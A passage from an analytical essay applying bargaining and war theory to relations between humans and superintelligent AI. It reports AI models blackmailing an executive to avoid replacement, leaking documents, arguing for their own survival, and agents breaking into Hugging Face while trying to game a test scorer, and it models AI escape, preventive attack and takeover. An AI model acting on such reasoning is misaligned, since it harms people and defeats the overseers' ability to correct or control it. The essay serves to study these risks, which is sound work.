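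A large advantage in striking first can also rule out peace when the balance of power isn't shifting. Suppose an AI would win 70% of the time if it struck first but only 40% of the time if humans did, and war would cost each side 10% of the stakes. To keep from attacking, the AI needs at least 60% of the stakes and humans need at least 50%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no division can satisfy both, although many would leave both better off than war. Fearon doubts that states have often been in such an extreme position, since the powers of 1914 had already lived in peace with the same weapons. Humans and AI have no such history. Powell (2006) argues that this problem and preventive war share a basic mechanism.

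### The dark forest

The best-known version of these arguments comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which a character explains why the universe seems silent. Every civilisation wants above all to survive, and civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter stays the same. When one discovers another, it cannot tell whether the other is friendly. Even if it guesses that the other is friendly, it cannot tell whether the other thinks the same of it, and so on without end. Liu calls this the chain of suspicion. A weak civilisation is no safer to ignore than a strong one, because a sudden leap in technology could make it the stronger of the two before anyone noticed. Each civilisation therefore hides, like a hunter in a dark forest, and destroys any others it finds.

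Schelling was writing about the Cold War, but his result counts against the chain of suspicion. The further links in the chain add nothing, whether or not the basic chance that the other side attacks is high enough to justify shooting. However, his proof assumes that both players know that chance, and two civilisations many light years apart wouldn't. Liu's story relies on that ignorance and on distances too great for a conversation to settle anything.

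The leap in technology is the stronger part of the argument because it is essentially Fearon's reason for a preventive attack. But an attacker also has to weigh the risks of shooting, which are very small in the story. A strike might miss a colony whose survivors would then want revenge, or reveal the attacker's location to a third civilisation. Staying quiet could therefore be safer than shooting.

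Relations between humans and an AI built on Earth would resemble the forest only in part. The two could talk, and the AI would probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would know humans quite well. Sudden growth in human power would still be a problem, because an AI that did not fear humans as they are might still fear the next machine they build.

### One breach among a thousand groups

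An AI deciding whether to trust humanity has to consider every government, army and company that could do it serious harm, and perhaps some small groups of clever people. Suppose there are 1,000 such groups, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking a promise of harmlessness. The chance that they all keep it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one breaks it is about 63%.

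| Groups able to do harm | Chance that each breaks the ethic | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.99% |

In Schelling's main example the limit was 50%. If humanity consisted of 693 groups, each 99.9% reliable, that would be enough to pass the limit, and an AI with those payoffs would attack.

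More time increases the danger, just as more groups do. Schelling also considered a game in which the players take turns and may attack by mistake on any turn. The small risks add up, so if the game is long enough, the first player attacks immediately. If the 0.1% is a yearly risk, 100 groups over ten years are as dangerous as 1,000 groups over one year.

The calculation probably overstates the risk from humans. A breach by one laboratory needn't be a catastrophe for the AI, which could deal with the offenders and leave everyone else alone. Groups also watch one another, and if they stopped nine breaches out of ten before any harm was done, the 63% figure would fall to about 10%. A cooperative ethic would therefore have to include some policing, and people would have to be willing to act against their own side on behalf of a machine. The calculation also assumes that groups act independently.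 If the same panic or political movement would set off many of them together, the chance of a breach would be below 63%, but a breach would do much more harm.

### What AI developers have promised one another

AI developers offer a test of how well human groups keep promises of this kind. They are few, they know each other, and several say publicly that a race to build superintelligence would be dangerous. Their promises not to race would also matter directly to an AI, because they could build its rivals.

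In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious, whether its values were good and how close it was, and a company that wanted to keep competing could sincerely answer any of those questions in its own favour.

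Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outsider could have held Anthropic to the original pledge, which was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *Voluntary Commitments* page describes that policy as voluntary and says it reflects Anthropic's view of best practice "as the AI landscape evolves".

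The change fits Fearon's model, since a company that pauses alone loses ground to those that don't. A promise to pause only when ahead may be more believable than a promise to pause whatever happens, because the company gives up less by keeping it. But it offers less reassurance to anyone worried about a close race, which is when a pause would matter most.

In September 2026 the leading companies came closer to a joint promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Three days after Amodei's essay, ETV Bharat reported, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied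 that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. At the end of the month six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

By early October the firm pledges covered inspection, while the harder promise, to slow down if others did, was still a proposal. OpenAI had stopped some of its training, the Associated Press reported in September, but it did so after its agents misbehaved, not to keep a bargain with its rivals. Inspection may still be the right place to start, since nobody can keep a bargain about speed without knowing how fast the others are going.

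States have even more difficulty making credible promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online post that applies Fearon's argument to an AI race between countries, estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone built superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over all others. No other country could then hold it to its treaties. The post observes that rivals might welcome the technology if its owner could guarantee to share the benefits and not dominate them, but the owner can't give that guarantee. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* adds that a government which believes a rival is about to take over the world with AI has a reason to attack first, even if the belief is wrong and the technology isn't possible.

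An AI that studied this record would find some goodwill but very little that binds humans to their promises. It would also see that humans have failed to reassure each other, despite a shared biology and several thousand years of practice, and so it might doubt their attempts to reassure a machine.

### Signals, disarmament and inspection

Promising peace would not help, because an attacker would promise it too. Fearon explains that a signal carries information only if sending it has large enough drawbacks that someone with different intentions might be unwilling to send it. Most of his examples, such as building weapons and mobilising troops, show that a state is ready to fight. To show that they are harmless, humans would need to do something that gives up little if they never mean to attack but a lot if they do, and destroying weapons is the obvious candidate.

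Schelling found that a player can benefit from visibly reducing its ability to surprise its enemy, or even from paying to improve the enemy's alarm system. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. Humans might do the equivalent by giving an AI early warning of any plan to shut it down, or by letting it keep a secure backup. That would be a real signal, but a disastrous one if the AI turned out to be hostile, because people would have given up the means of stopping it.

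Disarming can also invite further demands. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use the stronger position to demand more. Fearon suggests that Stalin had no way to guarantee he wouldn't, and that this may have helped to cause a war neither side wanted. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a bargain over an AI's off-switch, since a compromise would itself shift the balance of power and leave whichever side gave way weaker in every later negotiation.

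The rising side could instead hold itself back. European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, so that nobody would feel driven to attack them. In Goldstein's version, humanity would cap improvements in AI. This might work, but only if AI developers keep the sort of promise they have so far found hard to make.

Inspection also has risks. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders privately thought they had an even chance of beating Russia, while the Russians were confident that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan could have tried to correct this mistake by explaining how it planned to win, but that would have made it less likely to win. People who opened every laboratory and military base to an AI to prove they were not planning an attack would likewise show it how to defeat them. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that openness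 can also backfire if a country learns more about its rival and becomes more worried. The post suggests that lie detection could help, since AI might improve it enough to show whether leaders intend to keep the treaties they sign. That would help with a few leaders, but with 1,000 groups, somebody would have to test them all and keep testing them.

### Visible dispositions and readable programs

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that people could often recognise a trustworthy character without special equipment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he described people as "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. Someone disposed to cooperate with fellow cooperators can then do better than someone who exploits others whenever that is to their own advantage, because people will make agreements with the cooperator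 that they won't make with the exploiter.

How much visibility this takes depends on the payoffs and the share of cooperators. In one of Gauthier's examples, exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual non-cooperation 1/3 and being exploited 0. Suppose half the population are cooperators, two cooperators who meet recognise each other with probability a, and an exploiter fools a cooperator with probability b.

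- A cooperator starts from 1/3, gains 1/3 on recognising another cooperator and loses 1/3 on being fooled, so can expect 1/3 + a/6 − b/6.
- An exploiter also starts from 1/3 and gains 2/3 by fooling a cooperator, so can expect 1/3 + b/3.

The cooperator does better when a is more than three times b. If only a fifth of the population were cooperators, a would have to be more than six times b.

A superior intelligence might read people far better than they read each other, which would help anyone who was sincere. *Welcome New Players* notes that human signals work partly because people are bad at hiding their motives and their emotions show through. But an AI may be able to hide its own motives without any such limit, and humans who can't tell whether it will cooperate are in the position of someone for whom b is very high. An AI would also be reading people's present dispositions. It could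 be quite right that everyone alive meant well and still have no idea what their grandchildren would do. (Gauthier's argument is also confined to parties who can gain from each other's cooperation.)

Machines might do much better, since one program can read another. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, worked out the idea in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a program that chooses its move, and each program can read the other's code. One possible program cooperates if the other is identical to it and refuses otherwise. With the payoffs from Salib and Goldstein's attack game, two players who submitted this program would get 3,000 each, and a player who submitted anything else against it would get at most 1,000. Neither would gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even though the players meet only once and no court enforces an agreement.

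Requiring identical text is very strict, because two programs that behave identically would fail the test if their text differed by a single comma. *Welcome New Players* mentions later work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents that prove things about each other's code and may cooperate where theory would normally predict that they won't.

Humans are badly suited to this because a person has no source code to hand over. Even a perfect brain scan would describe someone who would keep learning and changing their mind, and humanity as a whole would have to submit a single program that every group then obeyed. Humans may also be unable to read the other side's code, since Goldstein counts the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among his reasons to expect misjudgements and war.

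People could instead delegate a promise to software that carries it out. *Welcome New Players* describes two collaborators, Alice and Bob, whose software agents release each person's share of the work automatically when the other's arrives. Anyone can inspect how the agents will behave. This could handle small exchanges between humans and an AI, but it would work much less well for a promise never to attack, because the people who own the machine could switch it off. If they could not switch it off and it controlled their weapons, the machine would itself be the kind of danger they were trying to reduce. AIs might also use these methods with one another and leave humans out. If several superintelligences could bind themselves to a common plan and humans could not, humans might be the only party that the others could not trust.

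### What developers have promised to AI systems

A few promises to AI systems already exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

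One of its reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it none, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. The argument about preventive attack predicts roughly this behaviour from an AI that is about to lose its influence. The evidence is weak, because the scenarios were invented and a model's behaviour in them may not reflect any settled goal.

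Preserving a model's weights after retirement could reduce its motive to escape by giving it some hope of being run again. A model that thinks it has a 5% chance of escaping and expects nothing from retirement has a reason to try. But if it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will later run it again and let it pursue the same goals to the same extent, it does better to wait.

But storage keeps a model from being lost without giving it any influence over the world. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, could not win games while in storage. The promise therefore best suits an AI that values existing for its own sake. *Model weight preservation*, an essay about the policy, reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It calls the commitment a good precedent, but says the case for it as a directly effective measure is weaker and more philosophically fraught than it looks.

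The promise is also a limited signal because it costs little to make. Anthropic describes it as a small and low-cost first step, and a developer with no concern for its models might make the same promise for the publicity. Its value will depend on whether the company keeps it when doing so becomes expensive. The company has at least begun to act on it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) reports that Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first of its models to go through the full process. TheZvi's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* praises the steps as going beyond anything he has seen at other AI companies, so an AI built elsewhere may have had no such promise. Any AI that weighed Anthropic's word would also know that the company had withdrawn its pledge to pause when keeping it looked like too great a sacrifice.

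### Too weak to threaten, too strong to trust

An ethic of harmlessness therefore seems either unnecessary or not credible. If humans are too weak to hurt a superior intelligence, it has no reason to act against them as a threat and gains nothing from a promise not to hurt it. If they are strong enough to hurt it, the promise would be valuable, but their strength gives them the means to break it and perhaps a reason to.

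Both halves of the dilemma are somewhat weaker than they sound. Very weak people might still be able to build a strong rival AI, so a promise not to build one could matter long after their armies had stopped mattering. Strong parties also trust each other when the gains from peace are large and the advantage of striking first is small. But the dilemma does show that an ethic can protect humans from the threat motive only while they are dangerous, and only if it is believed during that time.

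Humans may be able to make a believable promise of harmlessness during an intermediate period. Goldstein's analysis of war and the attack game both cover only AI of middling power, since a much stronger AI would have as little need to bargain with humans as people have to bargain with the ants they step on. In that middle range, courts and inspectors would still work. An AI that expected to become invulnerable within a few years would not need to risk a war if humans let it reach that point, so a believable promise not to attack it before then might be all it wanted from them.

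A short period would also reduce the risk that comes from having many groups that might attack. If 1,000 groups each had a 0.1% chance per year of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 8% over a month, compared with 63% over a year. But the period would be short only if the AI were growing very fast, and fast growth makes a preventive attack tempting. If the approaching loss of power made each group ten times as likely to attack, the one-month chance would rise to about 57%, which is above the limit in Schelling's example. Humans would also be giving up their last good opportunity to fight in return for the AI's promise about how it would treat them afterwards, when they could no longer enforce it.

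## Whether being harmless would be enough

If a superintelligence believed that humans would never harm it, it would have no reason to attack them in self-defense. How much safer that would make humans depends on how much of the danger came from this motive. In films, machines usually turn on people who are about to switch them off. If that were the main danger, being harmless would remove most of it.

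In the inequality V + E > R + pL, a promise of harmlessness that the AI believes lowers p (the chance that humans harm it) but not R (the value of their resources). It may also lower E, the effort of eliminating them, because people resist an attack with many of the same weapons and skills they would use to start one. Suppose humans are worth nothing to the AI (V = 0), E is 3, R is 2 and the expected harm pL is 0.5. The AI spares them, since 3 is more than 2.5. If they disarm so thoroughly that pL falls to zero and E falls to 1, the AI does better by killing them, since 1 is less than 2. People who gave up any wish to attack while keeping the means to defend themselves would avoid this problem, but their promise would be harder to believe.

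### Atoms and sunlight

The best-known statement of the resource motive comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for ...".

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) or another way of building very fast. It could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, and this would kill everyone unless it chose its plans partly by their effect on living things. Being peaceful wouldn't give the AI a reason to work around people, and without one it would kill them even if it had no reason to kill them.

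How much this applies depends on how far ahead of people the AI is. Yudkowsky observes that popular writing tends to picture a smarter machine as a human genius who patents inventions and makes money on the stock market. A hostile AI like that would be about as dangerous as a hostile genius. People could still beat it, so it would have good reason to fear them. He thinks the gap between species is a closer comparison. A wolf cannot understand how a gun works or how it is made. An AI that far ahead of people would have little to fear from them, but it could still use the atoms in their bodies.

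In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky put the argument in terms of opportunity cost. An AI that wants paperclips gets fewer of them if it leaves you alive. Caplan agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice.

The AI may give up very little by sparing humans, since human bodies and farmland are a minute part of what the solar system contains and it could mine asteroids instead. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares answers that an indifferent AI would take the biosphere as well as the sun, provided the biosphere held more energy than it took to collect. He recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years. Even a little extra energy early on could be worth having, because an AI that sends out its probes sooner can reach galaxies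 that would otherwise have moved out of range.

A superintelligence could also kill people without attacking them. Soares points out that if it surrounded the sun with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze. In a war, the effort of killing people is a reason to spare them. But if the AI took their sunlight, they would die unless it made an effort to save them, so being hard to kill would no longer protect them.

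The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an AI might kill people out of pure indifference, but he thinks three other causes are more likely. The most likely, in his view, is war between AIs. An AI that gets a few days ahead of its rival may end up with a much larger share of everything, so it might strip the Earth to grow faster even if AIs as a group gained almost nothing. The other two causes are weak AIs that kill to win or keep power, and AIs with particular preferences, such as wanting to turn the Earth itself into a data centre. Being harmless would help mainly with the weak AIs. Soares doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive lead quickly.

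Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough numerical estimates of what would happen if AIs took power with aims badly at odds with their developers' intentions.

| Cause of death | Expected share of people killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion by the AIs | about 30% | 15% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | about 25% | 5% |
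| AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | no separate figure (8% chance of many deaths) | 4% |

These are guesses, from notes whose author calls them low-effort and the topic very speculative, but we can use them to estimate the most that harmlessness could achieve. If we consider only expansion and takeover, and treat them as independent, about 48% of people die, because 70% survive the expansion and 75% of those survive the takeover. If harmlessness prevented every death in the takeover, 30% would still die. The chance of extinction from the two causes would fall only from about 19% to 15%.

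Harmlessness would therefore save many lives but do little to prevent extinction. Even this may overstate the number of lives saved, because Redwood Research includes deaths from failed takeovers in the second row, and some of those might occur however people behaved.

### How people treat harmless species

Humans gained power over other species through intelligence, so how they have treated those species is some guide to what a superior intelligence might do. The *Global Assessment Report* (2019) from IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, lists five direct causes of nature's decline: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation such as hunting and fishing, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. On land and in fresh water, changes in land use have done the most damage since 1970, and the most widespread of these is the spread of farming.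 In the sea, fishing has done the most damage. The report estimates that about a million species are at risk of extinction.

Most of this fits the resource motive or side effects. People clear the forests where beetles live to grow soybeans, and they kill cod to eat them. In a later assessment, from 2023, IPBES found that invasive species had played a part in 60% of recorded global extinctions. People often carried those species to new places by accident, or for reasons that had nothing to do with the animals that died out.

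The IPBES list has no separate item for deliberate persecution, the killing of animals because of the harm they do, though it does happen. Tasmania's government paid a bounty for thylacines, dog-like marsupials that farmers blamed for killing sheep, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. But being harmless has often failed to save a species. Steller's sea cows were slow, toothless animals that grazed on kelp. Europeans first described them in 1741, and within about thirty years hunters had killed them all for their meat and fat.

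This looks bad for harmless humans, but it may understate how much being a threat matters. Few species can seriously harm people, so people have had a reason to persecute only a few. They have persecuted many of the dangerous ones, and wiped out wolves over much of Europe and North America. Humans would be more like wolves than beetles to a young superintelligence, since they might switch it off or build it a rival.

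The comparison has other weaknesses. People ignore most species and avoid others, such as jellyfish, and greater ability can make a competitor easier to avoid as well as easier to kill. An AI might not want a wet planet with an atmosphere full of oxygen, and might build mostly elsewhere. On the other hand, people have a reason to stop short of destroying the living world, because they depend on it for air and food, and a machine that runs on electricity lacks that reason. Habitat loss is also largely caused by millions of people who find it hard to coordinate, whereas a single AI in control could decide to stop if it cared to.

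### Threats and goals in tests of AI models

With AI systems, researchers can take away the threat and see whether the harm stops. Aengus Lynch and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The company's plans also conflict with the goal the model received at the start.

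When models faced both replacement and a conflict of goals, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The researchers also tested the two pressures separately. Some models still resorted to blackmail when they were threatened with replacement, even though the replacement would share their goal. Some leaked confidential documents to a competitor when the company's plans conflicted with their goal but nobody meant to replace them. With neither pressure, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a paper about AI agents that cover up fraud and violent crime, describes the agents in Lynch's study as often defending their earlier goal against the company and a possible replacement.

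Either a threat or a conflict of goals was therefore enough to make some models cause harm. The leaks are more worrying for anyone who hopes to survive by being harmless, because the company suffered even though it did not threaten the model's existence. It could have removed the conflict only by giving up its own plans, which is much more to ask of people than a promise not to attack.

Fear is hard to separate from goal pursuit, even in principle, because a model that resists replacement may only be protecting its task, like Omohundro's chess robot. To judge a cooperative ethic, we need to know whether the AI would stop doing harm if humans stopped being dangerous to it.

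The researchers acknowledged that their scenarios were artificial. They put the compromising emails where the model would find them and deliberately left it few ways to reach its goal without doing harm. The models may also have suspected a test. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The higher rate in the runs it called real is not reassuring, but the gap shows how much the results depend on what a model believes about its situation.

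A model that has to blackmail an executive to get its way still depends on people, so its behaviour is poor evidence of how a more powerful system that doesn't need people would behave. Yudkowsky expected that an AI that could build things very quickly would not bother with blackmail.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on computer-security tasks, and nobody had told them to attack the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

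The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

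Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to attack mainly because they wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that the agents also gave this reason most often for joining. Other agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources. He does not list fear of people as a reason, and he found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They did try to hide their cheating, but mostly from the scorer.

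Some agents took risks with their own tasks to help the group. According to Greenblatt, agents recruited others to end their own runs deliberately, so that the rest could learn how the scorer responded. This doesn't look like self-preservation, but it may not have been much of a sacrifice, because some of the agents that took such risks thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

Hugging Face had done nothing to threaten the agents. They attacked it because they thought it might have something they wanted, which is the resource motive applied to information instead of atoms. A promise to be harmless would not have protected the company. Most of the agents active at the time joined the attack even though they knew it went beyond their assigned tasks, but at least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

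The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Most of the activity came from one internal model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, so other models might have given up sooner.

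Agents trying to pass a test also have little reason to think about what people might do to them next year. A superintelligence with plans for the next century would have more to lose from being switched off, so it might care more about human threats than these agents did, at least until people could no longer threaten it. The incident shows that an AI can do serious harm in pursuit of a goal without seeing its victim as a threat, but not how often a much more capable AI would do so.

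### What harmlessness might buy

Harmlessness could still matter a good deal early on, when humans may be the only serious obstacle to an AI. Christiano suspects that a weak AI might struggle to ensure humans were no threat without killing them. A very powerful one could protect itself with a trivial share of its resources. Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that it could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and that this would not take many resources compared with feeding them.

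Soares disagrees, because he thinks an AI would find it easier to destroy humanity than to build surveillance that could stop clever people from secretly making a rival. But his argument assumes that people would try to evade the surveillance. If they didn't, watching them would be much easier, and a young AI might do that instead of destroying them. Redwood Research adds that an AI might benefit from killing fewer people while it still needed human allies.

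Some invented figures show how valuable the extra time could be. Suppose that for five years a young AI has a 10% chance each year of wiping humans out because it fears them, and that its later expansion has a 50% chance of killing any who are left. Humans would have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving the first five years and about a 30% chance of surviving the expansion as well. If a cooperative ethic cut the yearly risk to 2%, those chances would rise to about 90% and 45%.

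Humans could lose this gain if they became harmless by giving up their means of stopping the expansion. In this example, an ethic that made them helpless in this way would leave them worse off overall if it raised the later risk from 50% to more than about 67%, even if it worked as intended during the first five years.

The extra years would be most valuable if people could use them to make the expansion less dangerous. They might try to give the AI reasons to keep humans alive, or build a second AI with humane values to protect them from the first. But the first AI would see such a rival as a threat, so an ethic meant to reassure it would have to stop every group able to build one. Yudkowsky thinks a strategy is unworkable if a few defectors can ruin it.

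## Treating weaker minds as one hopes to be treated by stronger ones

Around AD 64, the Roman philosopher Seneca advised his friend Lucilius, in his forty-seventh letter to him, to live with his inferiors, meaning slaves, as he would want a superior to live with him. Seneca owned slaves himself and did not propose abolishing slavery, but he thought masters should talk and eat with their slaves. Some of his reasons were moral, and others appealed to the master's self-interest. He argued that cruelty turns slaves into enemies, and that a man who has no master today may have one later, as Hecuba, the queen of Troy, did in old age.

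The British mathematician I. J. Good seems to have revived the idea in the 1960s as his Meta-Golden Rule. The evidence is a recollection in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, clearly remembered hearing of the rule in that decade but could not find where Good had published it. He brought it up while wondering what would become of human-level minds once much greater ones existed. He suggested that some human-level minds might spend their existence processing signals inside a larger machine.

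Vinge called the rule wonderful and paradoxical, and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The difficulty is that the reward must come from someone other than the recipient of the kindness. A neighbour I help can help me back, but sparing a pig does nothing for a superintelligence, which loses nothing by ignoring the favour.

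Good's rule therefore needs some link between how people treat weaker minds and how a stronger mind treats people. The stronger mind might learn from the human example, or treat humans as they treated it. It might fear a still stronger mind that protects the weak. Humans and the stronger mind might also reach their choices by the same reasoning, so that the choices tend to match.

### Learning from the human record

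Learning by example is the easiest link to test, because today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what people write about AI changes how an AI behaves. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards), on about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments.

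One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, in which AIs faced serious choices. In one model's documents the AIs chose badly, and in the other's they chose well, often after considering the bad option.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it secretly loyal to the model's values instead of the developers'. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model picked the harmful action.

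| What the model learned from | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, and it carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered. Bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. (A model that answered at random would pick the harmful action half the time, so some of these models had little room to get worse.)

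Much of the benefit remained after all the models had the same further training in following instructions and refusing unsafe requests. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model given bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model has seen plenty of it early on.

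This is encouraging for people who hope that a good record can influence a machine, or who worry that humanity is already doomed by its bad one. But the documents described AIs, and the models answered in the role of an AI assistant. A model may well copy what it reads about things like itself. To become kind to humans because humans had been kind to animals, it would have to learn a more abstract lesson about how the strong treat the weak, and count itself among the strong.

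It is not obvious that people should want a superior intelligence to draw that lesson. People write fondly about dogs but kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food. A machine that followed the human example might keep a few favourite humans and, if the rest were useful, farm them.

The experiment also didn't change how anyone behaved. The researchers had other AI models write about 15 million documents about events that never happened, and found that adding such documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. If invented kindness works this well, developers can get the benefit without anyone becoming kinder, and the proposal becomes another way to change the machine. Real kindness might still work better on a superintelligence that could tell which documents were fabricated, but nobody has tested this.

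The link therefore holds only if the superior intelligence takes its values from human writing, reads that writing as a lesson about how to treat humans, and keeps the lesson as it becomes far more capable. Multiple-choice tests of small models offer some evidence on the first condition and little on the others. Tice and colleagues also could not show that their method prevents emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly unsafe data starts to behave badly in general.

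An AI may have trouble keeping the lesson. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, imagines an AI that has learned what is good from examples labelled by people. When it becomes clever enough to re-examine the examples, it notices that people sometimes labelled things "good" that only looked good. The theory that best fits the data is then that "good" means whatever people would call good, and an AI that pursued this could succeed by deceiving them. An extraterrestrial intelligence would have learned nothing from humans.

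### Repaying how it was treated

Seneca describes a slave named Callistus, whose master put him up for sale among the worst of the household. Callistus later became one of the most powerful men in Rome, and Seneca saw him turn his former master away at the door. Treating a slave well is prudent if he may later become the stronger party.

This would give humans a reason to treat AI systems decently while those systems are still weak. According to one account of how to teach ethics to AGI, an ethical mind should act on principles that form a coherent whole, that others can understand, and that it has encountered both in its own experience and in what it observes. On this account, an AGI should therefore learn ethics by living in a social environment. This seems to imply that humans cannot teach it respect for other minds while treating it as a disposable tool, because its own experience would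 contradict the lesson.

The main objection is that gratitude is a contingent human trait. The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that feelings such as gratitude and resentment evolved because our ancestors lived among individuals who could repeatedly help or cheat one another. A superintelligence would not have that ancestry. It might reciprocate for strategic reasons, as the partners in Salib and Goldstein's scheme of trade do, but that would depend on what humans could still do for it. Soares describes an AI that wants only paperclips and cooperates whenever cooperation gets it more of them. Such an AI would feel no obligation to people for having built it by accident.

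An AI trained on human writing might learn gratitude from it, as a defender could argue, but it would presumably also learn to hold grudges like Callistus's. If it kept a record of how people had treated AIs, it would find that they had retrained its predecessors, retired them, and tested them with elaborate lies about invented companies. Whether these were injuries would depend on what the AI cared about. Anthropic's promise to preserve the weights of its retired models might make the AI think better of humanity, or perhaps only of Anthropic.

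Kindness to animals gives a superintelligence nothing to reciprocate, because the animals will not become that superintelligence. For reciprocity to save humans, the superintelligence must have something like gratitude among its basic motives, see itself as the one people treated well, and extend its gratitude to all humans, including the billions who had no part in building it.

### Someone stronger still

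Hecuba's fate suggests a link that doesn't depend on gratitude. Even a superintelligence might one day meet a stronger one, so it could want a rule that the strong spare the weak, and might follow that rule itself.

One can think of this as a contract between civilisations, each of which is stronger than some and weaker than others. They never have to meet to sign it, because each can work out what terms would suit them all. The argument needs four premises:

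1. The superintelligence cannot rule out that a stronger mind exists, or will exist.
2. The stronger mind could find out how it had treated weaker ones.
3. The stronger mind would treat it better if it had spared them.
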